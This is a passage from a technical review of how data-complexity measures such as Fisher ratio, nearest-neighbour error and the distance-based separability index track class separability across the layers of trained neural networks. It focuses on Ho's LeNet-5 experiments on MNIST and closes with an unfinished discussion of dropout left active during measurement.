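# Tracking class separability layer by layer through a trained deep network with data-complexity measures

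## Class separability, complexity measures and how they are computed at each layer

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "lorry". It works in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it by a fixed rule and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces one score per class. The list that a layer produces for one input is the layer's representation of that input. A list of *m* numbers defines a point in *m*-dimensional space, so each layer turns a thousand labelled photographs into a different set of a thousand labelled points.

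Class separability is how easy it is to tell points with different labels apart in a given representation. It is usually poor in raw pixels, since two photographs of cats can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a cat and a dog on the same sofa. It has to be good at the last layer of an accurate network, because the network predicts the class with the largest score. To find out where separability improves, researchers estimate it with one number at every layer and plot these numbers from the raw input to the output, which gives a layer curve. Most of the founding experiments date from 2016 to 2023.

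No layer can add information about the label, because every later representation is a function of the input. But the complexity of the rule needed to tell the classes apart changes from layer to layer. Complexity has several reasonable definitions, and a curve of separability across layers depends on which one is used.

### What the layers do

In *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers and the Development of a Separability Index*, Guan, Loew and Ko (2020) trained a small network on colour photographs. The network contains all the common kinds of layer. Its input is a 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

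The first layer is a convolution. It slides a filter, which is a 3 by 3 grid of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, producing a map of how strongly each spot matches the filter's pattern. This layer has 32 filters, so it outputs 32 maps, or 32,768 numbers in total. An activation function is then applied to each number separately. This network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Tanh, another common choice, maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without an activation function, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

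A pooling layer follows the second convolution and replaces each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring values with the largest one (other networks take the average). That leaves 8,192 numbers. Two more convolutions, with 64 filters each, raise the count to 16,384, and another pooling layer cuts it to 4,096. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The first has 512 outputs and the second has ten, one per class. A function called softmax then turns the ten scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

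Training adjusts the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers so that the network makes fewer mistakes on labelled examples. Pooling and ReLU have no weights, but they still rearrange the points, so they get their own places on a layer curve. The number of dimensions rises from 3,072 to 32,768 and then falls to ten, so any comparison between layers also compares spaces of very different size.

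### Four complexity measures

The complexity measures that researchers plot come from work that predates modern deep learning. In *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, Ho and Basu (2002) used the geometry of labelled points to describe how hard a classification problem is. They compared real problems with randomly labelled points, found that the real problems had clearly different structure, and concluded that at least two independent factors make a problem hard.

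*Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) compares 844 real two-class problems, drawn from 14 public datasets, with 100 artificial, randomly labeled problems that have between one and 100 dimensions. A flat boundary could separate the classes perfectly in 452 of the real problems. A good measure should put these 452 easy problems at one end of its scale and the random labelings at the other. Several measures roughly did so, but none completely separated the easy, harder real and random problems. Ho also stresses that a measure computed from a finite sample gives only "apparent complexity", since too few points can make a complex problem look simple or a simple one look complex.

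*How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) is the standard survey of data-complexity measures. It covers 22 measures and rescales them so that a high value always means a hard problem. Four of them are enough to follow most layer-by-layer studies. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of points, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a point and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label.

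The maximum Fisher ratio, F1, looks for one coordinate that separates the classes by itself. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂² along coordinate *k*,

$$F1 = \max_k \frac{(\mu_{1k}-\mu_{2k})^2}{\sigma_{1k}^2+\sigma_{2k}^2}$$

A large ratio means that the class averages are far apart relative to the spread around them. In a network each coordinate is the output of one unit, so F1 is the ratio for the single best unit. Two classes that only a combination of units can separate get a low F1, even if the gap between them is wide. The ratio also reduces each class to a mean and a variance, which works well for bell-shaped clusters but poorly for many other shapes. Papers differ in the direction of the scale. Lorena and colleagues report 1/(1 + F1) under the same name, so their F1 is high when the original is low.

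N1 starts from a minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that joins all the points into one connected network with the smallest total length. It is the share of points that have a link to a point of another class:

$$N1 = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \text{a tree link joins } x_i \text{ to some } x_j \text{ with } y_j \neq y_i\,\}\bigr|$$

The length of the crossing links does not affect N1, so the score can be high for perfectly separable classes if the gap between them is narrower than the usual spacing within each class. It can also be low for a complicated boundary if each class is tightly packed. The Henze-Penrose statistic, plotted in some later experiments, uses the same tree but counts links instead of points.

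Nearest-neighbour error, N3, is the share of points whose closest other point has a different label. Writing nn(*i*) for the point closest to *x<sub>i</sub>*,

$$N3 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y_{nn(i)} \neq y_i\,\bigr]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. This amounts to classifying each point by its nearest neighbour among all the others, a procedure known as leave-one-out. N3 depends on one neighbour's label and on nothing else: not on how far away that neighbour is, nor on how far away the other class is. It also misbehaves on tiny samples. With one point from each of two classes, each point's only neighbour belongs to the wrong class and the error is 100 per cent, although a straight line separates the two trivially. Ho met this effect in real problems with only two or three points.

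Linearity measures ask whether a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more) can do the job. The plainest of them, L2, is the error rate of a linear classifier *h* on the very points that it was fitted to:

$$L2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,h(x_i) \neq y_i\,\bigr]$$

Lorena and colleagues use a linear support vector machine for *h*, a method that looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin. L2 is zero for any classes the hyperplane separates completely, whether the gap between them is narrow or wide. A worse problem for studying networks is that a hyperplane can split *n* points in general position in any way once the space has at least *n* − 1 dimensions. A sample of 1,000 of the photographs above, in a pixel space of 3,072 dimensions, will normally meet that condition, so L2 can be zero before the first layer, and would be zero with random labels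 too. For this reason, researchers who study linear separability in networks mostly use linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's activations and usually scored on held-out examples.

### The same points, different verdicts

In Ho's collection of problems, N1 and N3 were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.96. L2 and N3 agreed less well, at 0.67. F1 and N3 were barely correlated, at 0.14, and the correlation was positive even though a high F1 should go with a low error.

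Suppose, for example, that one class fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it. Both classes have their mean at the centre, so the numerator of the Fisher ratio is zero along every coordinate, and rotating the axes does not change this. But if the points are dense enough, every point on the ring has a neighbour on the ring that is much closer than any point in the disc. Guan and Loew (2021), in *A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability*, computed a large set of measures for this arrangement and five others, each with 1,000 points per class in two dimensions. The table gives some of their results, with every column scaled so that higher values mean the classes are harder to separate. F1 is in its inverted form, and the last column is their own index.

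| Arrangement of the two classes | F1 (inverted) | N1 | N3 | L2 | 1 − DSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly mixed | 0.998 | 0.719 | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.994 |
| Interlocking spirals | 0.947 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.407 | 0.953 |
| Opposite quarters of a square (XOR) | 1.000 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.487 | 0.775 |
| Two crescents | 0.396 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.114 | 0.643 |
| Ring around a centre | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.458 | 0.545 |
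| Two separate blobs | 0.109 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.027 |

By F1 the ring is as hard as a problem can be, slightly harder than random mixing. By N3 it is perfectly easy. (N1 cannot quite reach zero, because the tree has to cross from one class to the other at least once. One crossing link touches two points out of 2,000, which gives exactly the 0.001 in the table.)

Guan and Loew count F1, L2, N1 and N3 as failures on this test. F1 and L2 rate the quartered square as harder than random labels, and N1 and N3 give the same score to spirals and blobs. Counting the matching scores as a failure seems harsh. With 1,000 points per class, spirals are as easy as blobs for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour, and N3 measures this correctly. Spirals are much harder for a classifier that has to draw a straight line, but N3 doesn't measure that.

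The Fisher ratio (F1) and N3 can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer, even when both are measured correctly. Suppose one class forms a ring around the other, and a layer outputs only each point's distance from the centre. F1 rises from about zero to a large value, while N3 stays at zero. A researcher plotting F1 would conclude that this layer does all the separating, while one plotting N3 would conclude that it does none. A layer that only rotates the points can cause the same disagreement. Rotation preserves distances, so N3 doesn't change, but F1 can change greatly if the rotation aligns the gap between the classes with one unit.

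### The distance-based separability index

The last column of the table comes from an attempt to use all the distances in the data at once. For each class *i*, Guan and Loew collect the distances between every two points of the class, and separately the distances from points of the class to points of all other classes. If *W<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) is the share of the within-class distances that are no longer than *d*, and *B<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) the same share for the between-class distances, then for *C* classes the distance-based separability index is

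$$DSI = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\;\max_d \bigl|\,W_i(d)-B_i(d)\,\bigr|$$

The term inside the sum is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The index relies on the fact that when two classes follow the same distribution, distances within a class are distributed like distances between the classes. Guan and Loew prove that, in the limit of infinitely many points, these distance distributions are identical if and only if the two classes have the same distribution. The index is therefore near 0 for thoroughly mixed classes and near 1 for well separated ones.

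Unlike N3, the index distinguishes spirals from blobs. However, it describes the overall arrangement of the classes and can miss what happens at the boundary between them. Guan and Loew themselves show two datasets with about the same index, one of which has a much more intricate boundary and is harder for a network to learn.

### Why nearest-neighbour error became a common choice

Ho (2022), in *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, tracks N3, the nearest-neighbour error, through a digit-recognition network. Ho chose N3 because, of the 22 measures analysed by Garcia, Lorena and colleagues (2018) in *Classifier Recommendation Using Data Complexity Measures*, it was reportedly the strongest predictor of classifier accuracy. The 2018 study trained regression models to predict how accurate various classifiers would be on datasets from OpenML, a public repository, in order to recommend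 a classifier for a new dataset without trying them all.

A ranking in lecture slides by Garcia (2019), *Data Characterization for Meta-Learning*, supports the same conclusion. Among the dataset features that a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) relied on to predict performance, N3 ranks first, followed by two other scores based on nearest neighbours. But one of the four classifiers in those slides is itself a nearest-neighbour method, so part of N3's success there is nearly guaranteed. The evidence is also limited to differences between datasets. Neither source tests the further assumption that N3 tracks the relevant differences between successive layers of one network, where the points stay the same and only their coordinates change.

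N3 also needs no tuning beyond the choice of a distance, and it handles any number of classes directly, whereas the survey's version of L2 splits the problem into pairs of classes and averages the results. N3 values are also easy to interpret. With ten equally common classes and randomly assigned labels, N3 would be about 0.9, and a lower value means that neighbours share labels more often than they would by chance.

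The same quantity circulates under another name. Kalhor, Saffar and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Dataflow through layers of Deep Neural Networks in Classification and Regression Problems*, define a separation index for layer *L* as the share of points whose nearest neighbour in that layer has the same label:

$$SI_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y_{nn_L(i)} = y_i\,\bigr] = 1 - N3_L$$

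The separation index equals one minus N3, so as one rises across the layers, the other falls by the same amount. Kalhor and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which a point counts only if all of its *r* nearest neighbours share its label. This partly corrects N3's reliance on a single neighbour, because a point surrounded mostly by other classes no longer counts just because its nearest neighbour shares its label. They applied the index to the layers of VGG-16, an image network, and expected it to rise steadily through the feature-extracting layers of any well-designed network. They based this expectation on an argument about generalisation, illustrated with hand-drawn curves, so experiments are needed to test whether real networks behave that way.

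### From trained network to layer curve

The procedure is much the same whatever the measure. Ho's version, written in the programming library PyTorch, runs as follows.

1. Train the network, or download a trained one, then freeze its weights and switch it to evaluation mode.
2. Choose a sample of labelled inputs.
3. Pass each input through the network and save the numbers at the entry and the exit of every layer. PyTorch has a function for this, called a forward hook.
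4. Flatten each saved block of numbers into one long list, so that 32 maps of 32 by 32 values become a point with 32,768 coordinates.
5. Compute the measure on the labelled points, separately for each place in the network.
6. Plot the values in order, from the raw input to the output.

Several of these steps can affect the curve. Some layers behave differently in evaluation mode than in training. Dropout, for instance, sets a random share of its inputs to zero during training but should leave them all unchanged in evaluation mode. A network can also separate its own training examples far better than new ones, so curves from training and held-out data describe different things. A larger sample is denser, so its points have closer neighbours, which can change N3 even when the network is the same. Curves are therefore comparable only if they come from samples of equal size.

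Euclidean distance, the usual choice, compares two flattened outputs position by position. If two images show the same shape but one is shifted a few pixels, an early convolutional layer produces similar patterns in different positions, so the two points can lie far apart. Units with large values also dominate the distance, even if they are unrelated to the classes. Multiplying one unit's output by a hundred would leave F1 unchanged but could change N3 substantially.

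Distance-based measures are slow to compute on large datasets because they need every pair of points, which for 50,000 images means about 1.25 billion pairs at each layer. Guan and colleagues needed about 20 hours to compute their index once for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A random subset of 1,000 images took 30 seconds and gave an average value of 0.104, compared with 0.0945 for the full set. A subsample is therefore good enough to detect large differences between layers, but risky for small ones.

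The same work contains an early example of a layer-by-layer curve. Guan and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) on nine artificial datasets, each made of two clusters of points in a plane, with more overlap from one dataset to the next. The index was always higher at the output than at the input, but at some of the hidden layers it fell below its value for the raw data. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the changing number of dimensions, from two to 16, 32, 16 and finally one, may be responsible. They did not test this idea, for example by holding the width constant. The curve is also consistent with another explanation, that the hidden layers stretched the clusters into shapes that the next layer could easily use but that scored badly on a measure built from all distances.

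Researchers have recently revived F1 to follow separability through a system. Sadough, Hens and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPROBE*, apply it to recordings of forearm muscle activity from people making the gestures for rock, paper and scissors. They use the original form, in which higher means better separated, and compare two gestures at a time. Paper and scissors had the lowest ratio in the raw recordings, and the classifiers confused that pair most. Rock and scissors were well separated in the middle stage but less so just before the final decision. *TRIPROBE* attributes this drop to ineffective learning in the layers between.

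That last inference is shaky, because the three stages *TRIPROBE* measures do not belong to one network. The first is the recordings and some hand-made features. For the second, *TRIPROBE* trains a separate autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input) for each gesture. The third is the layer just before the output of a small classifier, whose input comes from another autoencoder trained on both gestures of the pair. A drop from the second stage to the third is therefore a difference between two separately trained systems. The second stage has another problem if, as the description suggests, each gesture passes through its own autoencoder. Coordinate 17 of the "rock" encoder then has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of the "scissors" encoder, so a high Fisher ratio between them may reflect the separate training runs more than how distinguishable the gestures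 are.

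## Nearest-neighbour error through a small digit-recognition network

In the 2022 experiment, Ho measured N3, the nearest-neighbour error, for every representation inside a single network, so differences between separately trained systems could not affect the curve. The network recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Ho presented the work that August at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition in Montréal. The network, dataset and measure are all simple and well known, and Ho hoped others would reproduce the results and use them as a baseline.

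### From 1,024 numbers to ten

The network is LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun designed in the 1990s for low-resolution black-and-white images (Kainz, *Deep Learning* lecture slides). Ho took a published PyTorch version and kept its settings. Ho trained it for 15 epochs, or full passes through the training set, in batches of 32 images with the Adam optimiser, a common method for adjusting weights. Ho used one random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights.

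The table follows one image through the network. The last column gives the number of trainable weights, including one constant per filter or output.

| Stage | Output | Numbers per image | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 pixels | 1,024 | none |
| First convolution and tanh | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 4,704 | 156 |
| First pooling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 1,176 | none |
| Second convolution and tanh | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,600 | 2,416 |
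| Second pooling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 400 | none |
| Third convolution and tanh | 120 single values | 120 | 48,120 |
| First linear layer | 84 values | 84 | 10,164 |
| Second linear layer | 10 scores | 10 | 850 |

The filters are 5 pixels wide, so they fit into 28 positions along a row of 32 pixels. Six filters therefore turn 1,024 numbers into 4,704. The extra numbers add no degrees of freedom, since they all depend on the same 1,024 pixels. Average pooling cuts the count to a quarter, 1,176. The second convolution raises it to 1,600, and after that it only falls. The filters in the third convolution are exactly as large as their input maps, so each fits in only one position and the layer is equivalent to a fully connected layer.

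LeCun's original network connected each map in the second convolutional layer to only some of the maps before it, mainly to save computation. The modern version connects them all. This probably makes little difference to accuracy. *Kernel-based Translations of Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports 98.68 per cent on the MNIST test set with the original connections and 99.12 per cent with all of them.

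Ho computed N3 at the entry and exit of every layer after each of the 15 epochs. This gave 15 curves for the training images and 15 for the test images, with the network's own classification error plotted at the end of each.

### Changes along the network and changes during training

Each curve shows how N3 changes from layer to layer. Comparing the 15 curves at one layer shows how training changed that layer's representation.

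N3 generally falls along each curve. Ho saw no obvious break in the trend between the layers up to the third convolution, which programmers usually describe as a feature extractor, and the last two layers, which they describe as a classifier. The fall across the initial layers is also largely steady, except when Ho inserts dropout layers.

Across epochs, early training lowered N3 at most layers, and by far the most at the final ones. N3 stayed nearly the same at the initial convolution and pooling layers over all 15 epochs. Ho offers two possible reasons. The first is that some of these layers have few or no adjustable weights. The second is that training calculates corrections at the output and passes them backwards, so they may shrink before they reach the first layers. The weight counts fit the first reason, since the first two convolutions hold only 2,572 of the network's 61,706 weights,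 or about 4 per cent. Ho did not measure the size of the corrections, so the second reason remains a guess.

The reduction from 1,600 dimensions in one layer to 120 in another could explain part of the fall in N3 between them. Comparing epochs at a single layer avoids this problem because the layer's number of dimensions stays the same throughout training.

N3 also fell along with the network's classification error. This is almost inevitable at the output, because a 4 that the network mistakes for a 9 has scores like those of a 9, so its nearest neighbour among the outputs will usually be a 9. The agreement is a useful check on the measurement but weak evidence about what happens in earlier layers.

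The large changes at the end of the network also need careful interpretation. Ho's code listing has no activation function between the last two layers. If the listing is complete, these layers together amount to one linear map from 120 numbers to ten. That map cannot straighten a curved boundary between two digits, but it can lower N3 a great deal just by shrinking the directions in which images of the same digit differ. N3 could therefore drop sharply there even if earlier layers had already completed the harder task of arranging the digits so that flat boundaries can separate them.

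Ho's last main finding is that N3 fell faster on the training images than on the test images, and kept falling after the first few epochs without a matching improvement on the test images. Ho concludes that later training was "largely just fine-tuning the network to the training data", which is overfitting. But there are six times as many training images as test images, and that alone can change N3.

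### Why the number of images matters

N3 can fall as points are added, even if the classes and the gap between them stay the same. Suppose class A occupies a ruler from 0 to 10 centimetres and class B from 11 to 21, with the points of each class evenly spaced from end to end. With two points per class, A has points at 0 and 10, and B at 11 and 21. The point at 10 is one centimetre from the nearest B point and ten from the only other A point, so it counts as an error. So does the point at 11, and N3 is 50 per cent. With six points per class, the spacing is two centimetres. The points at 10 and 11 are still errors, but they are now two out of 12, so N3 is 17 per cent. With 12 points per class, the spacing is 0.91 centimetres, less than the gap, and N3 is zero.

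In spaces with more dimensions, it takes many more points to reduce the spacing. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, worked out how this affects nearest-neighbour classifiers that run on transformed data, such as the output of a network layer. For two classes, they proved an upper bound on the excess error, meaning the expected error minus the lowest error that any classifier could reach on the raw data:

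$$\text{excess error} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right) + O\!\left(L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt[4]{\mathcal{L}}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of neighbours that vote on the label, *n* is the number of labelled examples and *d* is the dimension of the transformed data. *L* limits how steeply a function that estimates the class probabilities from the transformed points can change, and $\mathcal{L}$ is that function's mean squared error. To halve $(k/n)^{1/d}$, *n* must grow by a factor of 2<sup>*d*</sup>, which is four in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. A layer can have a similar effect without extra examples by reducing the dimension or by making the class probabilities change more gradually.

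The bound does not apply directly to N3, because the first term never shrinks with a single neighbour. In practice, though, accuracy with one neighbour also depends on more than dimension. On a set of Yelp reviews, Rimanic and colleagues found transformations with the same number of dimensions but drastically different nearest-neighbour accuracy. The shrinking dimension in LeNet-5 may help lower N3, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

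On MNIST's raw pixels, nearest-neighbour error falls as the training set grows. Whitelam (2018), in *Simple coarse graining and sampling strategies for image recognition*, gave each test image the label of the most similar training image, measuring similarity by the angle between the two images. The error was about 10 per cent with about 900 training images and about 2.8 per cent with all 60,000. It fell roughly as a power of the number of images, and interpolating between these two figures gives about 5 per cent for 10,000 images. Ho used Euclidean distance, for which *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) gives an error of 3.09 per cent with the full training set.

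If Ho had computed N3 on all 60,000 training images together, the training curve would therefore have started at about 3 per cent and the test curve at about 5, before the network had processed the images. To avoid this gap, Ho divided the training images into six subsets of 10,000, computed N3 within each and took the average. Each training and test image then had the same number of potential neighbours.

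This makes the two sets of curves comparable, but their height still depends on the choice of 10,000 images. With enough images, almost the whole fall from the first layer to the last would disappear, because the error would already be low in raw pixels. Rimanic and colleagues cite a classical result that, as examples accumulate, the error of a one-neighbour classifier approaches at most twice the lowest possible error. The best methods in Whitelam's comparison had an error of about 0.2 per cent on MNIST, so with unlimited images the nearest-neighbour error in raw pixels should be at most about 0.4 per cent.

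A falling N3 curve therefore partly reflects a drop in the number of labelled examples needed to tell the digits apart by proximity alone. The digits are already distinguishable at the input, but this method needs a huge number of examples there. In the later layers, it works well with 10,000.

### Training on a sixth of the images

Ho also retrained the network from scratch on 10,000 images, taking every sixth image of the training set. This tests the effect of training on fewer examples, which is separate from the effect of using fewer images to calculate N3. The table gives the network's own classification error in per cent.

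| Epoch | 60,000 images: training error | 60,000 images: test error | 10,000 images: training error | 10,000 images: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

Both networks ended with an error of 0.3 per cent on their own training images, but the one trained on fewer examples made more than twice as many mistakes on the test images. N3 shows the same pattern. In the final layers of the network trained on 10,000 images, it fell to about 0.3 per cent for the training images but stayed above 2 per cent for the test images. With the full training set, it fell below 1.5 per cent for the test images. If about 1.5 per cent of 10,000 test images have the wrong neighbour, the sampling error is about 0.12 percentage points,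 so a gap of half a point between the networks is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. The gap could still vary with the random seed.

The smaller training set was also slightly harder than the test set to begin with, as its N3 was higher at the entry to the first layer, where the network has no influence. This makes its very low N3 at the output more striking, and Ho's explanation that the network overfitted to the images it had seen is convincing.

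The two training runs also differed in how many times they adjusted the weights, which complicates the comparison. Both lasted 15 epochs, but at 32 images per batch, the full run made about 28,000 adjustments and the reduced run, with 10,000 images, made about 4,700. The full run reached 4,700 halfway through its third epoch, when its test error was between 2.6 and 2.2 per cent, close to the reduced run's final 2.6 per cent. The test errors alone therefore don't rule out that the reduced run simply needed more training. This is unlikely, because it had almost no training errors left to correct and its test error had barely changed since epoch 10, but a run matched for the number of adjustments would have settled the question.

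The table also complicates Ho's statement that later training hardly helps on new images. With the full training set, test error fell from 1.7 per cent at epoch 5 to 1.2 per cent at epoch 15, a drop of nearly a third. Ho's own comparison of the two runs also describes test-set N3 as continuing to drop in the final layers when the network has all 60,000 images. It would be fairer to say that improvement on new images slows down in the full run and more or less stops in the reduced run.

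### What a stable curve implies about the early layers

Ho suggests that curves like these might help network designers find redundant layers, which contribute nothing to separating the classes. The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that training the initial convolutions was wasted effort, even though N3 hardly changed there over 15 epochs.

Ho drew no curve for the network before training. The earliest curve comes after epoch 1, when the full run had adjusted the weights 1,875 times. If the first layers learn quickly, most of their improvement could have come before that point, and every later curve would look flat. This is plausible, because *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* reports that layers near the input tend to settle sooner than deeper ones, and attributes this to more stable gradients, the values used to adjust the weights. The curves would also look flat if, as Ho suggests,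 the corrections fade on their way back through the network. A curve for the untrained network would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether N3 in the first layers fell during the first epoch or never changed.

Even if N3 had not changed since the start, the layers could still have learned something useful. A convolution could learn to detect strokes that later layers need, while the class of nearly every image's nearest neighbour stays the same.

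*Generalizing the Convolution Operator in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) contains a more direct test, on a different network for the same digits. The network's accuracy was 99.138 per cent with every layer trained, and 98.245 per cent with the convolutions frozen at their random starting weights. The paper concludes that training the convolutions accounts for less than 0.9 per cent of the accuracy. That is correct, but freezing them also doubled the error, from 0.86 to 1.76 per cent. Random convolutions are still good enough to get most digits right, and a network with random weights reaches 99.4 per cent in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018).

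Such effects are hard to see on MNIST because its digits are easy to tell apart. By the estimate above, when 10,000 images are compared by their raw pixels, about 95 per cent already have a nearest neighbour showing the same digit. The entire fall in the test curve therefore comes from a few hundred images.

On harder datasets, the nearest-neighbour error falls at a different depth. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) introduced neighbourhood overlap, which in one version is the average share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that have its label. With *k* = 1 it equals 1 − N3. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applies it to ResNet152, a much deeper image network, on several datasets. For MNIST, the overlap is already about 0.78 at the input and is one from the third block onwards. For CIFAR-10, it only begins to rise in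 that block, around layer 34. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the main rise comes around layer 142. The overlap at the input differs partly because a random neighbour is far more likely to have the right label with ten classes than with 1,000. But the depth of the rise clearly depends on the dataset as well as the network, so the gradual fall in error through LeNet-5 on MNIST is a poor guide to image classifiers in general.

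Using a single random seed is probably less of a problem for the curve's overall shape than for its details. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) placed nearest-neighbour classifiers at many layers of three kinds of network, using the 30 nearest training images to predict each label. For every image they recorded the prediction depth, the point from which these predictions all agree with the network's final answer. They used four image datasets and up to 250 networks per experiment. An image's prediction depth was highly consistent between random seeds. The average depth rose with the apparent difficulty of the dataset, and was lowest for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and highest for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

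The answers themselves were less stable. Networks trained with different seeds and different selections of training images usually agreed on the class of an image with a low prediction depth, but when the depth was high, the answer often depended on the particular run. This matters for Ho's final layers, where the remaining test errors come from a small number of difficult images. With one run, we can't tell whether another seed would produce a similar average from a partly different set of mistakes or shift the average by a few tenths of a point. Ho acknowledges that it remains to be seen how sensitive the curves are to other design choices.

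*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an interactive program that follows individual images in this way. For each image, it shows the prediction depth and, at each layer, the share of neighbours that have a different label. This share is essentially N3 for one image, with several neighbours instead of one. The program compresses the representations and searches for neighbours approximately to run faster, so its scores may differ slightly from exact ones.

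There is also evidence that the layers where N3 changes least during training can be the ones a network depends on most. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (*Are All Layers Created Equal?*, 2019) trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. Resetting the first layer did severe damage, while resetting any later layer did little harm. Which layers matter also depends on the task. In *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), disabling any one of layers 15 to 45 of a deep network had almost no effect on MNIST, but nearly all of the first 40 layers mattered on CIFAR-100.

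## Rises in complexity across dropout and batch-normalisation layers

In the basic LeNet-5, nearest-neighbour error (N3) falls fairly steadily from input to output. Ho found that it repeatedly rises in LeNet-5 with added dropout layers and in two deeper networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. Ho describes dropout and batch normalisation as regularisation, meaning protection against overfitting, and reports that both make the classes harder to tell apart by distance.

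### Dropout in LeNet-5

Ho added four dropout layers after convolutions, as is common practice. The layers set each incoming value to zero with a probability of 0.2. Ho trained this network once on all 60,000 images and once on the subset of 10,000.

N3 jumped at every dropout layer and then fell sharply, with both training sets and on both training and test images. The jumps shrank over the 15 epochs but never disappeared. Ho calls the effect intriguing and describes it as damage that the network "needs to work hard to repair".

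The table gives the networks' own classification errors after epoch 15, in per cent.

| Network | Training images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| With dropout | 60,000 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Basic LeNet-5 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| With dropout | 10,000 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Ho points out that the dropout network behaves more similarly on training and test images. The gap between training and test error narrowed only because training error rose more than test error did. The dropout networks made over 60 per cent more mistakes on test images. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each test figure is between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of test images can't explain the increase.

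Dropout also slows training, as Ho notes, and test error was still falling at epoch 15, so it is fairer to compare the networks at equal training error. The basic network reached a training error of 1.7 per cent after epoch 3, with a test error of 2.2 per cent. The dropout network reached 1.7 per cent at epoch 15, with a test error of 2.0 per cent. The 0.2-point difference is about as large as the sampling error. With 10,000 training images, dropout looks worse on this comparison. The basic network's training error passed 2.4 per cent between epochs 3 and 5, and its interpolated test error at that point is about 3.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for dropout. Stopping the basic network early would have narrowed the gap about as well as dropout did.

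### Why the curve should have been flat

Ho writes that the images went through the trained network in evaluation mode. In that mode, according to PyTorch's *Dropout* documentation, a dropout layer returns its input unchanged, so N3 must be the same before and after the layer. A jump in N3 suggests that dropout was still active when Ho recorded the values, though Ho does not report that it was.

A plotting mistake that shifted the layer labels by one position could also make a jump appear at the wrong layer. But the basic network has no such jumps at its convolution or pooling layers, so it is unclear which layer the jumps would really belong to.

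Leaving dropout on during measurement is an easy mistake. Ho measured the network after each of 15 epochs, and a program that alternates between training and measuring has to switch modes every time. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022) lists improper switching as a known coding problem. Its example is the reverse case, in which a developer forgets to return to training mode, so dropout stays off during later training.

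A layer can also keep behaving as it does in training after the model is switched to evaluation mode. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a program that looks for silent bugs in PyTorch models. One of its 18 checks runs the same inputs through a model twice in evaluation mode and compares the outputs, which should be identical. This check caught a real bug in a FlashAttention-2 module that kept dropout active in evaluation mode. Running the check on Ho's network, or subtracting a dropout layer's input from its output, would show whether dropout stays active there too.

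If dropout was active, it affected more than the four layers with jumps, because every later layer also received noisy inputs. The curves would then show the complexity of the inputs that later layers received during training, but not whether training with dropout produced better-separated representations. Ho would have to compare the two networks with dropout off to determine that.

### How active dropout changes distances

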